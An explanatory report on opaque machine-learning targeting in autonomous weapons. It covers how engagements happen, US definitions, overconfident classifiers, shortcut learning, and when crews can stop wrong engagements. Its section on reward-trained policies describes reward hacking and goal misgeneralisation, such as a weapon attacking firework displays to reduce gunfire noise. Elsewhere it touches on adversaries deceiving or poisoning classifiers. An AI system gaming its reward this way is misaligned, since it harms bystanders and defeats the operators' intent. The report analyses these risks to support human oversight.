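# Opaque machine-learning targeting and the problem of stopping a wrong engagement in time

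## How an autonomous weapon comes to fire, and what counts as an unexpected engagement

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. An engagement is one use of force against one target. Navies and air-defence units have operated such weapons for decades, chiefly guns and missiles that shoot down incoming missiles and aircraft faster than a crew could. Engineers wrote the rules those weapons use to pick targets. Newer weapons rely partly on machine learning. Engineers train a model on many labelled examples, such as images of vehicles, and the training sets the millions of numbers that turn a new image into a label. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, and it is hard to work out from the numbers, which is why learned models are called opaque.

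Opacity matters most when a weapon fires at something its operators did not foresee. They must work out whether it has responded well to something they cannot see or has gone wrong, and they may have only seconds to stop it. The best publicly documented cases of automated weapons hitting the wrong target involve rule-based air defences, and a human often made the decision to fire, so these cases are only an analogy for weapons that use machine learning.

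### One engagement, step by step

An autonomous weapon might be a battery of guns and small missiles that guards an air base against attack drones. The sequence of steps that leads such a weapon to fire is fairly standard, though designs differ and makers seldom publish which steps run on learned models.

An autonomous weapon starts with sensor measurements, such as radar echoes or camera pixels. Detection means concluding from these measurements that something is there. Radar systems usually apply a fixed rule that counts an echo as a detection if it is far enough above the background noise. Camera systems usually use a neural network, a learned model built from layers of simple arithmetic, which draws a box around part of the picture and gives it a score. Tracking then joins detections from successive moments into one moving object with a position, speed and heading. Most tracking software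 uses fixed equations to predict where the object should be next and to pick the new detection that fits best. People do little in these steps beyond deciding where to point the sensors, though an operator can delete a track that is plainly clutter.

Classification gives the track a type, such as attack drone, bird, friendly aircraft or airliner. Older defences apply written criteria such as speed, height, heading and whether the aircraft answers a coded radio query that identifies friends, so an engineer can trace a wrong label to the criterion that produced it. A learned classifier takes in the image or radar signature and returns a score for each type, and a preset threshold turns the score into a label. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), as summarised by the news magazine Outlook India, an autonomous weapon's sensors pick up characteristics such as heat,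 movement, shape or speed, and the weapon compares them with a predefined target profile. With a learned classifier, much of that profile is stored in the model's numerical parameters, where the crew cannot read it. An operator can still overrule the label if the display shows it in time and gives some reason to doubt it.

Threat ranking orders the tracks by danger, commonly by how soon each could reach the base. Weapon assignment matches guns and missiles to tracks according to range, remaining ammunition and the chance of a hit. Fixed formulas usually suffice for both, and an operator can reorder the list or withhold a weapon. But the formulas use the classifier's label without checking it. If the classifier labels a bird an "attack drone", the system ranks the bird and assigns a gun to it as it would for a real attack drone, and every step after the mistake works as designed.

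Designs differ most at the moment of firing. The software first checks limits that commanders set beforehand, such as no-fire zones. Some designs then wait for a person's consent, some fire unless a person objects, and others fire without human input. Flight to the target may take a second or two for a gun round and many minutes for a drone. An operator cannot recall a shell but can turn away a missile or drone that has a radio link and an abort function. Jamming can cut that link, and it is one of the reasons armies want weapons that guide themselves. A munition with its own camera may also run detection and classification again on the final approach, so the machine-learning software can make a second decision after a person last looked at the target.

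### Who selects the target

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its glossary classes a weapon as *semi-autonomous* if an operator decides which targets to engage, even if software acquires, tracks and identifies potential targets, cues them to the operator, ranks the selected ones, times the shot and steers the munition to the target. The operator may choose an individual target or a "specific target group", meaning a discrete group such as one particular formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank is not a specific target group, so a munition sent after that formation is semi-autonomous, while the same munition sent to search a valley for any tank of a given model is autonomous.

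The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is not entirely firm. The Department of Defense also applies the term "semi-autonomous" to a homing munition that finds its target only after launch, provided the crew's procedures maximise the probability that only the chosen target will be in the seeker's field of view when it switches on. Human selection of the target then depends on the crew correctly predicting what will be in view.

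In *supervised* operation, the weapon acts unless a human stops it. The Department of Defense calls such a weapon "operator-supervised" and defines it by the operator's ability to intervene and stop engagements before damage reaches unacceptable levels, even when the weapon has failed. This definition assumes that the operator will have enough time to intervene. In *fully autonomous* operation, nobody can intervene after activation, or nobody is watching. The department's directive has no separate term for this and includes both kinds of operation under "autonomous weapon system".

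Military writers often describe the three arrangements as having a human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop. According to Outlook India, these are not agreed legal categories, and how much control people really have depends on the weapon's design, how it is deployed and whether an operator can intervene before the engagement. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. However, Outlook India reports that states agreed on basic elements of a definition in September 2026, in talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms.

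### The US definition of an unintended engagement

To prevent unintended engagements, the Department of Defense directive imposes duties on those who build, approve and use these weapons. It calls an engagement unintended when the weapon uses force on people or things that the operators or their commanders "did not intend to be the targets of U.S. military operations", or when it causes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. This definition is somewhat broader than that of a wrong engagement, which is an engagement of a person or object that the operators did not intend to attack. For example, if a missile hits the truck its operators intended to attack but kills more bystanders than those limits allow, the engagement is unintended but not wrong in this sense.

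The text dates from January 2023, when it replaced a 2012 directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days to issue an update, and that deadline passed by the end of September. News searches turned up no published update, though one may exist, so this section uses the 2023 definitions.

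The definition depends on what the operators intended, and with autonomous weapons that intention may not be specific. As Outlook India notes, a person may activate a weapon on a general target profile without knowing which object it will engage, or when. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), an opinion piece arguing for a treaty, adds that the model has learned what a category of target looks like but has never been shown the object it will strike. If operators send a weapon against "military trucks in this area" and it hits an ambulance painted green, they did not intend to attack an ambulance. If it hits an army truck carrying prisoners, the answer is less clear, because they intended the category and never considered the case. The definition still works for most engagements, but it works less well the more freedom the weapon has.

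### Unexpected and wrong are different things

An unexpected engagement is one that the operators did not foresee, whether it proves right or wrong. What they can foresee depends on the weapon's expected envelope, which is the range of conditions and behaviour that engineers tested and operators learned to expect. The Department of Defense does not use the term, but it requires a new senior review when a modified weapon's algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. Those five items are a reasonable checklist of what an envelope has to specify.

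Suppose the battery at the air base runs in supervised mode. Testers flew three types of attack drone at it, and its crew expect it to fire at small, slow objects coming from the north.

A drone of a known type comes in from the north and the battery destroys it. This engagement is expected and right.

The next evening a friendly reconnaissance drone flies home along the same path with a broken identification transmitter, and the battery fires on it. The crew, looking at the display, also took the drone for a threat, so they don't notice the mistake until someone recovers the wreckage. The engagement was wrong, but the crew expected it. A crew that intervenes only when the weapon surprises them will miss every error of this kind.

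On the third day the guns turn south and fire at what looks on the camera feed like an empty line of trees. Soldiers walk over and find the remains of a new type of enemy drone, which the radar had detected flying low among the branches but the crew had not seen. The engagement was unexpected but correct, and if the crew had halted the guns in time, the attack would have got through.

If the soldiers instead find a farmer's crop-spraying drone behind the trees, or the farmer, the engagement was both unexpected and wrong. At the moment of firing, the crew saw the same display and the same empty trees as in the previous case, and had the same few seconds to act.

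Whether a weapon's behaviour is surprising depends on the crew as much as on the weapon. Poorly trained operators may be surprised by behaviour that the testers saw many times, and a weapon may leave its envelope while everything on the screen still looks routine.

### What is in use in late 2026

Most of what armed forces openly describe is semi-autonomous. In September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry announced that it had tested drones from seven makers with Brave1, a state-backed defence-technology cluster. According to *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*, a report on the news site Censor.NET, each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Passing required two hits in three attempts, and six of the seven makers passed. The ministry also claimed that hits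 with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, and said that a human decides whether to use the weapon. All of this comes from the ministry, without an independent count. Центр журналистских расследований's *Минобороны и Brave1 испытали дроны с ИИ-донаведением* (2026) relays the same announcement, so it confirms only that the ministry made it. The ministry describes its new interceptors against Shahed attack drones in a similar way. In Outlook India's summary, an operator selects the target and gives the command, and the interceptor then guides itself.

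Evidence of weapons that choose their own targets is much thinner. Ukrainian officials and outside specialists think a Russian drone did so in a July 2026 strike in Zaporizhzhia. Apart from that strike, the most discussed case is a Ukrainian test of ten autonomous drones that came to light in June 2026. 24 Канал's *Автономный украинский дрон тайно уничтожал российских солдат* summarises what Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told *New Scientist*. He said that about two years earlier, near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, a team launched ten quadcopters in a mode called "Terminator". The drones flew to a set area and searched it for targets with onboard AI. They sent back no video, accepted no commands, and were meant to destroy whatever they found. Human pilots later flew ordinary drones over the area and saw, in Kokhanovskyy's words, a couple of soldiers and one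 truck.

Nobody has published footage or other proof. The claim comes from a man who builds such drones, and the deaths were inferred from what lay on the ground afterwards, on a front where many other weapons were killing people. Castellanos-Jankiewicz treats it as established that the drones killed at least two combatants, which may well be true but still rests on the maker's account. Even on that account, no one saw what the drones fired at or passed over, so nobody can tell which of the four cases above any of the ten flights belonged to. 24 Канал adds that the test remained a single experiment because Ukrainian rules in effect forbid AI to make the final decision to strike. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, of a Ukrainian regiment for unmanned systems, confirms that his own soldiers use automatic lock-on and final guidance but no drones that select and hit targets without an operator.

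US policy is moving towards AI that acts under human supervision. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, says the revised US targeting doctrine foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and allows that future warfare may require completely autonomous ones. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. That can be literally true only if "AI" excludes older rule-based defences such as Phalanx, a ship's gun that in its automatic mode finds, tracks and fires at incoming missiles by itself. Neither the doctrine's description of future systems nor the official's statement is evidence of how any fielded weapon behaves.

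### Judging and stopping

The crew who watched their guns fire into the trees have to judge whether the weapon has found a real target that they missed or has mistaken something harmless for one. The Department of Defense lists possible causes of a failure, including coding errors, broken communications, jamming, decoys, human error and situations that nobody anticipated. Several of these would look alike from the console. With a learned classifier, the crew also cannot look up the rule that produced the label.

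If the weapon has gone wrong, they also have to stop it before it does more harm. Whether they can depends on the halt time, which runs from the first wrong engagement until a stop takes effect. It includes the time they need to notice, judge and give the order, and the time the order takes to reach the weapon and work. The order can't call back rounds already in the air.

Easing one of these two problems makes the other worse. A crew can shorten the halt time by stopping the guns at the first surprise and investigating afterwards, but if the surprise was a real attack, this leaves the base undefended. The Department of Defense acknowledges this trade-off. It aims to reduce unintended engagements to an acceptable level while the weapon still does its job, which rules out a weapon that never fires. If the crew instead keeps the guns running until it is sure, the base stays protected against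 the new drone, but the farmer remains in danger while the crew decides.

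## Why the reasons for a learned targeting decision are hard to see

When the guns at the air base fire into the trees, the crew's display may show a label and a number, such as "attack drone, 0.98". The number looks like the probability that a drone is there, and it may be close to that for familiar targets in familiar conditions. Otherwise it can be badly off because of how a classifier produces it.

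### From pixels to a decision

An image reaches the classifier as a grid of numbers, at least one per pixel. The first layer of the network multiplies small patches of the grid by *weights*, the numbers set during training, and adds up the results. A large sum means the patch resembles some simple pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. Most networks then replace negative sums with zero and pass the results to the next layer, which combines the simple patterns into larger ones in the same way. After many layers, a final round of multiplying and adding produces one raw score for each class.

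An engineer who has a model's weights can repeat every step of its computation, but no step is a reason in the ordinary sense, such as "it has a turret and tracks". Lenhard, Kels and Koch tested drone detectors with between 3 and 44 million weights in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026). Hardly any one of those weights stands for something a person could name.

A function called softmax then turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

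$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the raw score for class *i*, *e* is about 2.718, and the sum runs over all the classes in the training labels. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives an image raw scores of 6 for tank, 2 for truck and 1 for bus. The exponentials are about 403.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 413.5. So "tank" gets 403.4/413.5, or 0.976, while "truck" gets 0.018 and "bus" 0.007. If the threshold is 0.9, the software labels the object a tank.

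If the camera then turns to a combine harvester, which appeared in none of the training images, and the classifier again produces scores of 6, 2 and 1, it labels the harvester a tank with a confidence of 0.976. The formula uses only the scores, so the result cannot reflect whether the training data contained anything similar. Softmax depends only on the differences between the scores, so low scores of −4, −8 and −9 also give "tank" 0.976. The figure is a share among three options, calculated as if one of them must be right.

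Many detectors avoid part of this problem by scoring each class separately, usually with the formula $1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the raw score, so an object can get a low figure for every class. But a harvester with a raw score of 6 for tank would still get 0.998.

### What calibration measures

Developers can check confidence figures against results. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the detections with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. The standard measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error. Testers sort detections into bins by confidence, take the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct detections, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

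$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \rvert$$

In this formula, $n_b$ is the number of detections in bin *b* and *N* is the total. Suppose a test yields 100 detections with an average confidence of 0.9, of which 70 are correct, and 100 with an average confidence of 0.6, of which 60 are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0, so the error is 0.1.

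A detector's confidence can be too low as well as too high. Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, studied detectors that look for people in thermal images from drones flying at 60 to 130 metres, where the people fill on average less than a thousandth of the picture. A common way to improve calibration is to train the detector to be confident only where its box overlaps the true box enough. On a person 4 pixels wide and 12 high, a box that is off by two pixels sideways and one vertically has an overlap score of only 0.30, so the training counts a detection that sits on the person as a mistake. In the images where people stood out least, this training raised a variant of the calibration error that also accounts for how well each box fits, from 0.069 to 0.076.

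The surroundings also changed the detector's confidence, even though the person's pixels stayed the same. When Zhang and Su pasted people from images where people barely stood out into images where people stood out clearly, confidence rose by about 0.15. The reverse move lowered it by about 0.11. Both figures exclude the effect of pasting itself, but they come from only 44 and 36 cases, respectively.

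A well-calibrated detector can still be a poor one. A detector that always reports 0.6 and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but it would be terrible for use in a weapon. Confidence also matches accuracy only on average, in conditions like those of the test. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, a 2026 paper on road vehicles, reports that in an experiment by Kuzucu and colleagues on foggy street scenes, recalibration improved the confidence figures, but fog still made the detector worse at locating objects.

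### High confidence on unfamiliar input

Sensor data unlike the data a model was trained on is called out-of-distribution input. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) applies the term to both unfamiliar scenarios and classes missing from the training data, so a harvester would count as a missing class and a tank in snow might count as an unfamiliar scenario. Chen (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection with Gaussian Processes*, attributes overconfident mistakes on such input to a "closed-world assumption", which means that developers build the network as if every input will belong to a class it was trained on.

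The common remedy of treating anything below a certain confidence as unknown proved inadequate, according to the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025). The range of unknown things is too large to cover, and some images that belong to no known class still score high.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune showed the second problem in 2015, in *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled*. Leading networks assigned generated images that people could not recognise to everyday classes with more than 99% confidence. In 2019 Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf showed mathematically why this can happen in networks that replace negative sums with zero. As the input moves away from the training data, the raw scores eventually grow linearly, and the gaps between them nearly always grow too. If moving twice as far out doubles the scores from 6, 2 and 1 to 12, 4 and 2, the softmax probability of "tank" rises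 from 0.976 to 0.9996, even though the object is no more like a tank.

Neither result shows how often this happens to a weapon. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately searched for their images, and real sensors cap pixel values, so no object is infinitely far out.

Recent tests on thermal and radar images are closer to battlefield conditions. Lenhard and colleagues, most of them at the German Aerospace Center, trained detectors to find drones in thermal video. The detectors repeatedly labeled aircraft as drones, and in one example the detector also missed the real drone in the same frame. Stray characters from the camera's on-screen text also triggered detections. On one large set of test videos, 3% of detections were false when the training videos came from the same collection. The share reached 76% when they came from elsewhere. One detector trained on another collection kept it to 14% but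 missed 89% of the drones.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested classifiers on images from synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture of the ground from radar echoes. Of 40 types of civilian vehicle, 30 had training images from the viewing angle used in the test, while the other ten had images only from an angle 45 degrees away. The network identified those ten correctly 9% of the time and misclassified them as one of the other 30 types 89.5% of the time. It did better, at 22.4%, when no vehicle had training images from the test angle. The network had apparently learned to associate the look of that angle with the 30 types.

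Shaya calls these mistakes confident but reports no confidence figures, and Lenhard and colleagues counted every detection with a confidence of at least 0.25. Both studies therefore show that unfamiliar conditions produce wrong labels, but not how high the confidence scores for those labels would be. Separate monitors for unfamiliar input exist because the classifier's own confidence score is a poor guide to whether an input is unfamiliar.

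### Shortcut learning

A network can also be right for a reason that has little to do with the target. Training strengthens any pattern that separates the classes. If the tanks in the training images mostly stand on sand and the trucks on tarmac, the network can learn to tell them apart by the ground. Researchers call this *shortcut learning*.

MSTAR, the standard public set of radar test images, contains ten types of military vehicle, and networks now label about 99% of its images correctly. Shaya blacked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and trained a network on the 16-pixel border that remained. The network still identified the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On the newer set of 40 civilian vehicles, a network given only the background was correct 63.3% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

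This shows that the background contains enough information to name the vehicle. A network given the whole picture might still not use it, so Shaya also changed the scene. A network trained on two plain settings scored 96.8% on new images from those settings, but 22.8% in three cluttered places that were not in its training data. A second network, trained and tested on the vehicles alone, scored 30.8% in the new places. The background that had helped in the familiar settings therefore lowered accuracy in the new ones. But it accounts for only part of the collapse, because accuracy was still very poor without it.

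More training on radar images did not stop a model from relying on the background. Shaya also tested SARATR-X, which had first learned from about 180,000 radar images. It scored 99.1% on MSTAR, the same as the ordinary network, but 79.2% on the image borders alone, six points higher than the ordinary network. A buyer who saw only the overall MSTAR scores could not have told the two models apart. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) had already found that such models can use the texture of the background for recognition.

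### Policies that learn from reward

Some decisions in a weapon, such as how to manoeuvre or when to launch the next interceptor, have no labelled right answer. Engineers can train a network to make them by *reinforcement learning*. The network, called a policy, takes in the current situation and gives each available action a probability, often through softmax. In a simulator, the software picks actions by these probabilities, plays the engagement to its end and adds up a reward, say 10 points for each attack drone destroyed and minus 1 for each interceptor used. Training then changes the weights so that actions from high-scoring runs become more probable. After many runs the policy may perform very well, but the process neither requires nor stores a reason for any action.

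Suppose a policy for the air base learns to hold back half its interceptors. It may do this because late shots hit more often, or because every simulated attack came in two waves and saving ammunition for the second worked better. Nobody can tell which reason is correct by watching the policy in the simulator. The difference shows only when a real attack comes in a single wave and half the interceptors stay on the ground.

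*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes goal misgeneralisation, in which a system performs well in training and then pursues a different objective in new circumstances. It also describes reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing what its designers wanted. In the paper's example, a weapon that must reduce the sound of gunfire attacks building sites and firework displays. The paper's scenarios are invented, and it contains no experiments.

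The clearest military demonstration is the AlphaDogfight Trials, a US contest in simulated air combat in which AI pilots outperformed human pilots in several respects. In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) considers it almost certain that some of the AI pilots' decisions were opaque. It is unclear whether any fielded weapon chooses its targets with a learned policy like theirs.

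### Fixed models and models that keep learning

If nobody changes the weights after deployment, the model in the field is the one that testers examined. After a wrong engagement, engineers can run the recorded sensor data through it again and expect to reproduce the scores. A fixed model can still surprise its crew, because a new input can produce new behaviour without any learning.

A fixed model can become less accurate as the war changes, even though its software stays the same. Colijn and Podar mention new uniforms and altered surroundings, either of which can have this effect.

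A model that keeps learning in the field might keep up with changing conditions, but each update moves it further from the version that passed the tests. Colijn and Podar warn that the changes could exceed what operators can monitor. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, add that if a system can rewrite its own program during operation, nobody can be certain afterwards which code was running. A complete log of the updates would help, though investigators would then have to examine many versions instead of one.

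IEET's *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* calls it "foolhardy" to deploy systems that can alter their own algorithms. McFarland and Assaad, whose legal analysis Wood summarises, argue that such learning calls for a far stricter weapons review but does not by itself make a weapon illegal or inherently unpredictable.

Engineers sometimes retrain the model at a base and send out a new fixed version every few weeks or months. Each version stays the same while in use, but Wood and Rebera point out that the next one may arrive before anyone has fully reviewed the last.

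### Opaque and unpredictable are different things

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes between whether a system does what people expect (predictability) and whether people can follow the reasons for what it does (understandability).

An opaque system can be fairly predictable. If tests show that a classifier mistakes buses for trucks at dusk, the crew can plan around this without knowing why it happens. A transparent system can also be hard to predict. Wood quotes Holland Michel's example of a drone that maps a network of tunnels. The drone may be technically predictable and very reliable, but its operators still cannot say in advance what it will do because they don't know what is in the tunnels.

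Wood concludes that the useful question is whether people can predict what a system will do *given* a particular input. Opacity makes this prediction harder. An engineer can use a short list of written rules to work out what a system will do in an untested situation, but with a learned model the engineer mostly has to run the input and see. There are far too many possible inputs to run them all.

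In UNIDIR's announcement of a later report, Holland Michel went further and called the failures of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Unforeseeable" seems too strong. The radar networks' performance did collapse in new places, but their dependence on the background could have been found beforehand, and Shaya's checks took only two extra training runs for each test.

Written rules don't guarantee transparency either. Wood and Rebera distinguish systems that nobody could understand even in principle from systems that are opaque in practice to a particular user, given that user's skills. They regard rule-based AI as generally transparent, which is reasonable for an engineer who has the code and time to study it, but an air-defence crew has neither. Even twelve yes-or-no criteria allow 4,096 combinations, and rules can interact.

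Suppose one rule keeps the last known speed of an aircraft when the radar briefly loses it, and another labels fast aircraft hostile if they do not answer the identification query. A friendly jet with a broken transmitter slows down to land just as the radar loses it. The software keeps the old speed, and the display shows the jet as hostile. Each rule is sensible, but the crew does not see either one being applied. An engineer can still find the two rules in the log afterwards.

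### Whether reliability is enough

Human soldiers are opaque too. A soldier who fires at a truck cannot report what his visual cortex did, and his later account may be mistaken or self-serving. Commanders send him out anyway because of his training and record. By the same reasoning, a weapon should be judged by how often it is right, and its inner workings should be left to engineers.

Wood defends a similar view. He notes that nobody can say in advance exactly what human soldiers would do in the tunnels either, and he argues that a weapon's users mainly need to know when it works and when it doesn't. Kroll (2018) also prefers evidence about the system as a whole to explanations of each action, but he wants that evidence to come from rigorous design and evaluation. He also rejects the idea that some systems are bound to be inscrutable.

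This argument is persuasive when the question is whether to field a weapon. If a learned classifier caused fewer wrong engagements than human crews in thousands of realistic trials, it would be odd to prefer the crews because their mistakes feel more familiar. Opacity also matters less where there is little that could be mistaken for a target. Wood makes this point about combat between fighter jets, where he considers mistaken targeting much less likely.

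But a reliability figure applies only to the conditions in which it was measured. Shaya's network was 96.8% reliable, but became less so when the scenery changed. People also do worse in strange surroundings, but a soldier who learned to recognise lorries in a desert would hardly miss most of them in a factory yard. Others can also guess roughly when he will struggle, such as in the dark or after two nights without sleep, whereas nobody on the crew would guess that a classifier depends on the texture of the ground.

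The weapon's average accuracy is also a poor guide to whether an engagement that surprises the crew is wrong. In a hypothetical example, 10 of every 1,000 engagements are wrong, and 8 of those 10 surprise the crew, as do 30 of the 990 right ones. The weapon is right 99% of the time overall, but it is wrong in 8 of the 38 engagements that surprise the crew, or about one in five.

A soldier asked why he chose a target might answer, "There's a man with a launcher by the second tree." His answer is useful because it tells others where to look, even if it doesn't accurately describe how his brain reached the decision. A targeting system's output of "Attack drone, 0.98" gives them a label and a confidence score, but no reasons they can check. Explanation methods are meant to provide such reasons.

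Wood and Rebera stand between the two camps. They accept that people can use opaque systems responsibly without a full explanation, but by default they would not deploy one if a deterministic system or a human can do the job. They treat judgment as a limited resource. Their example is a commander who can cope with the present threat but expects to be overwhelmed if the enemy opens another front. If no person or simpler system can share the load, she may give the opaque system a limited task, such as shooting down incoming missiles and drones. She should also know the system well enough to sense when it is near its limits, much as a handler knows a dog.

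Wood and Rebera's argument is philosophical, and they do not test whether commanders can judge their own exhaustion that well. The comparison with a dog also depends on feedback. A handler sees what the dog does every day, but the ten quadcopters in the reported Ukrainian test sent back no video, so their operators could not watch them choose targets. And if engineers replace the model every few weeks, the crew may have got to know a version that the gun no longer uses.

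## Telling adaptation from malfunction

When the guns at the air base turn south and fire into trees that look empty on camera, the crew may be watching an *adaptation* or a *malfunction*. An adaptation is a change of behaviour that suits new conditions and serves the operators' intent, while a malfunction is behaviour that defeats that intent. The guns move and fire the same way in both cases, and at least six causes could explain what the crew sees.

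### Six causes of one surprising act

The guns may be responding correctly to data the crew doesn't have. For example, a radar may have detected a new type of drone among the branches, where the camera cannot pick it out.

What looks like a malfunction may be a new tactic that works. Suppose engineers trained a weapon's aiming software by trial and error in a simulator, and it learned to fire at a gap in the tree line a moment before a drone comes through. The crew would see the weapon fire at an empty gap, and then see a drone fly into the burst.

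A badly specified goal could produce the same burst. If the training reward counted every track that vanished from radar, the system may have earned as much for shooting at a crashed drone as for shooting at a flying one, so the guns would now waste ammunition on wreckage in the trees.

Or the input may be unfamiliar. For example, if the training images included no crop-spraying drones, the classifier will give such a drone one of the labels it has.

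The enemy may be deceiving the weapon. In *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022) describe how an adversary can make a learned classifier mislabel an input by changing it so slightly that people hardly notice. An adversary can also corrupt the data from which a model learns. Either way, the software could classify something harmless in the trees as an attack drone while the crew sees nothing unusual.

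The last possibility is a fault in a sensor, a data link or the software. A real drone might be coming from the north while a faulty link reverses its bearing, so that the guns turn south. Some faults stay hidden until a particular condition occurs. In 2007 a group of US F-22 fighters lost navigation, fuel systems and some communications at the international date line. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, counts six aircraft, while Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, counts eight. Some part of the code apparently could not handle the change of date, and Scharre points out that testing had not revealed this.

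A correct response to hidden data and a useful new tactic both serve the operators' intent. The other four causes defeat it, and they can overlap. For example, an enemy may deceive a classifier by showing it something unlike its training data, and a badly specified goal may do no harm until the system meets an unfamiliar situation.

### What would tell them apart

| Cause | Evidence that would separate it from the others | Available within seconds? | Remedy |
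|---|---|---|---|
| Right response to data the crew lacks | Another sensor shows a hostile object at the aim point | Sometimes, if the display includes that sensor | Let the weapon continue, and give the crew the missing data |
| Useful new tactic | The same act gives better results over many engagements or simulations | No | Let it continue, then test the tactic and teach crews to expect it |
| Badly specified goal | Engineers find that the act earns reward without serving the commander's purpose | No | Halt the weapon, correct the goal and retrain |
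| Unfamiliar input | A monitor finds the sensor data unlike the training data | Sometimes, though unfamiliar input can still get the right label | Hand the decision to a person, then collect examples and retrain |
| Enemy deception | Different kinds of sensor disagree, and investigators later find signs of tampering | The disagreement sometimes, the reason for it rarely | Halt the weapon or rely on another sensor, then strengthen the model |
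| Fault in sensor, link or software | A self-test fails, a reading is physically impossible, or a spare unit gives a different result | Often for a dead component, rarely for a subtle software error | Halt the weapon, repair it and check every copy |

Much of the evidence that arrives quickly is ambiguous. If the radar reports an object where the camera shows only trees, the crew can't tell from the disagreement alone whether the radar has found a hidden drone, is faulty, or is being deceived.

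Even with more time, it is hard to tell a useful tactic from behaviour caused by a badly specified goal. One success may be luck, so engineers need many trials before they can call a tactic good. To recognise a badly specified goal, someone must know both what the commander wanted and what the system was rewarded for, and a gun crew is unlikely to know the second.

Engineers need to know which malfunction occurred because the remedies differ. Retraining can help a classifier that doesn't recognize crop-sprayers, but it won't fix a link that reverses bearings, which may need a new cable. While the guns are firing, the crew only has to judge how likely it is that any malfunction has occurred. It can add the probabilities of all four kinds without knowing which one it faces.

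### How much a warning sign is worth

Suppose that 10% of the engagements that surprise the crew are wrong. Out of 1,000 such engagements, 100 are wrong and 900 are right.

Right engagements often surprise the crew because the target is hidden. Suppose the crew sees no target on the camera feed in 50% of right engagements and 60% of wrong ones. Out of 900 right engagements and 100 wrong ones, the crew would see no target in 450 right ones and 60 wrong ones. The probability that an engagement is wrong when the crew sees no target is then 60/510, or about 12%, barely more than the 10% before the crew looked.

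Suppose the crew has a second radar, independent of the one that guides the guns, and it shows nothing at the aim point either. This happens in 60% of wrong engagements but only 5% of right ones. That is 60 of the 100 wrong engagements and 45 of the 900 right ones, so the probability of error is 60/105, or about 57%.

Both results come from Bayes' rule:

$$P(W \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid W)\,P(W)}{P(S \mid W)\,P(W) + P(S \mid R)\,P(R)}$$

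An empty camera feed and an empty radar display are equally common when an engagement is wrong, but the camera feed is more often empty when the engagement is right, so it is weaker evidence of a malfunction. To judge such a sign, the crew needs to know how often it appears when the weapon is working well as well as how often it appears when the weapon is malfunctioning. A high confidence score is similarly weak evidence that the engagement is right if the classifier also gives high scores to kinds of objects that were not in its training data.

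A second sign of error adds evidence only if it can fail separately from the first. If it is as informative as the empty radar and fully independent of it, the two together raise the probability of error to 94%. If both signs depend on the same antenna and always appear together, the probability stays at 57%.

These percentages would be hard to obtain for a real weapon. Testers can fly drones at the battery and record how often each sign appears when the guns engage correctly. Wrong engagements are rarer, and the ones that matter most may come from conditions nobody thought to test. So the 5% could be based on plenty of data, but the 60% would be closer to an educated guess.

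### When the crew should stop the guns

A probability of error is not yet a decision. Let *p* be the probability that the engagement is wrong, $C_s$ the loss from stopping a right engagement and $C_w$ the loss from allowing a wrong one. If the crew stops the guns, it loses $C_s$ whenever the engagement was right, so its expected loss is $(1-p)C_s$. If it lets them fire, its expected loss is $pC_w$. Stopping is better when

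$$pC_w > (1-p)C_s, \quad \text{which means} \quad p > \frac{C_s}{C_s + C_w}$$

The right-hand side is the stopping threshold, and it depends only on the ratio of the two losses.

| Losses | Threshold | Empty camera feed (12%) | Empty second radar (57%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong engagement costs ten times as much ($C_w = 10C_s$) | 9% | Stop | Stop |
| Both cost the same ($C_w = C_s$) | 50% | Continue | Stop |
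| Stopping a right engagement costs twice as much ($C_s = 2C_w$) | 67% | Continue | Continue |

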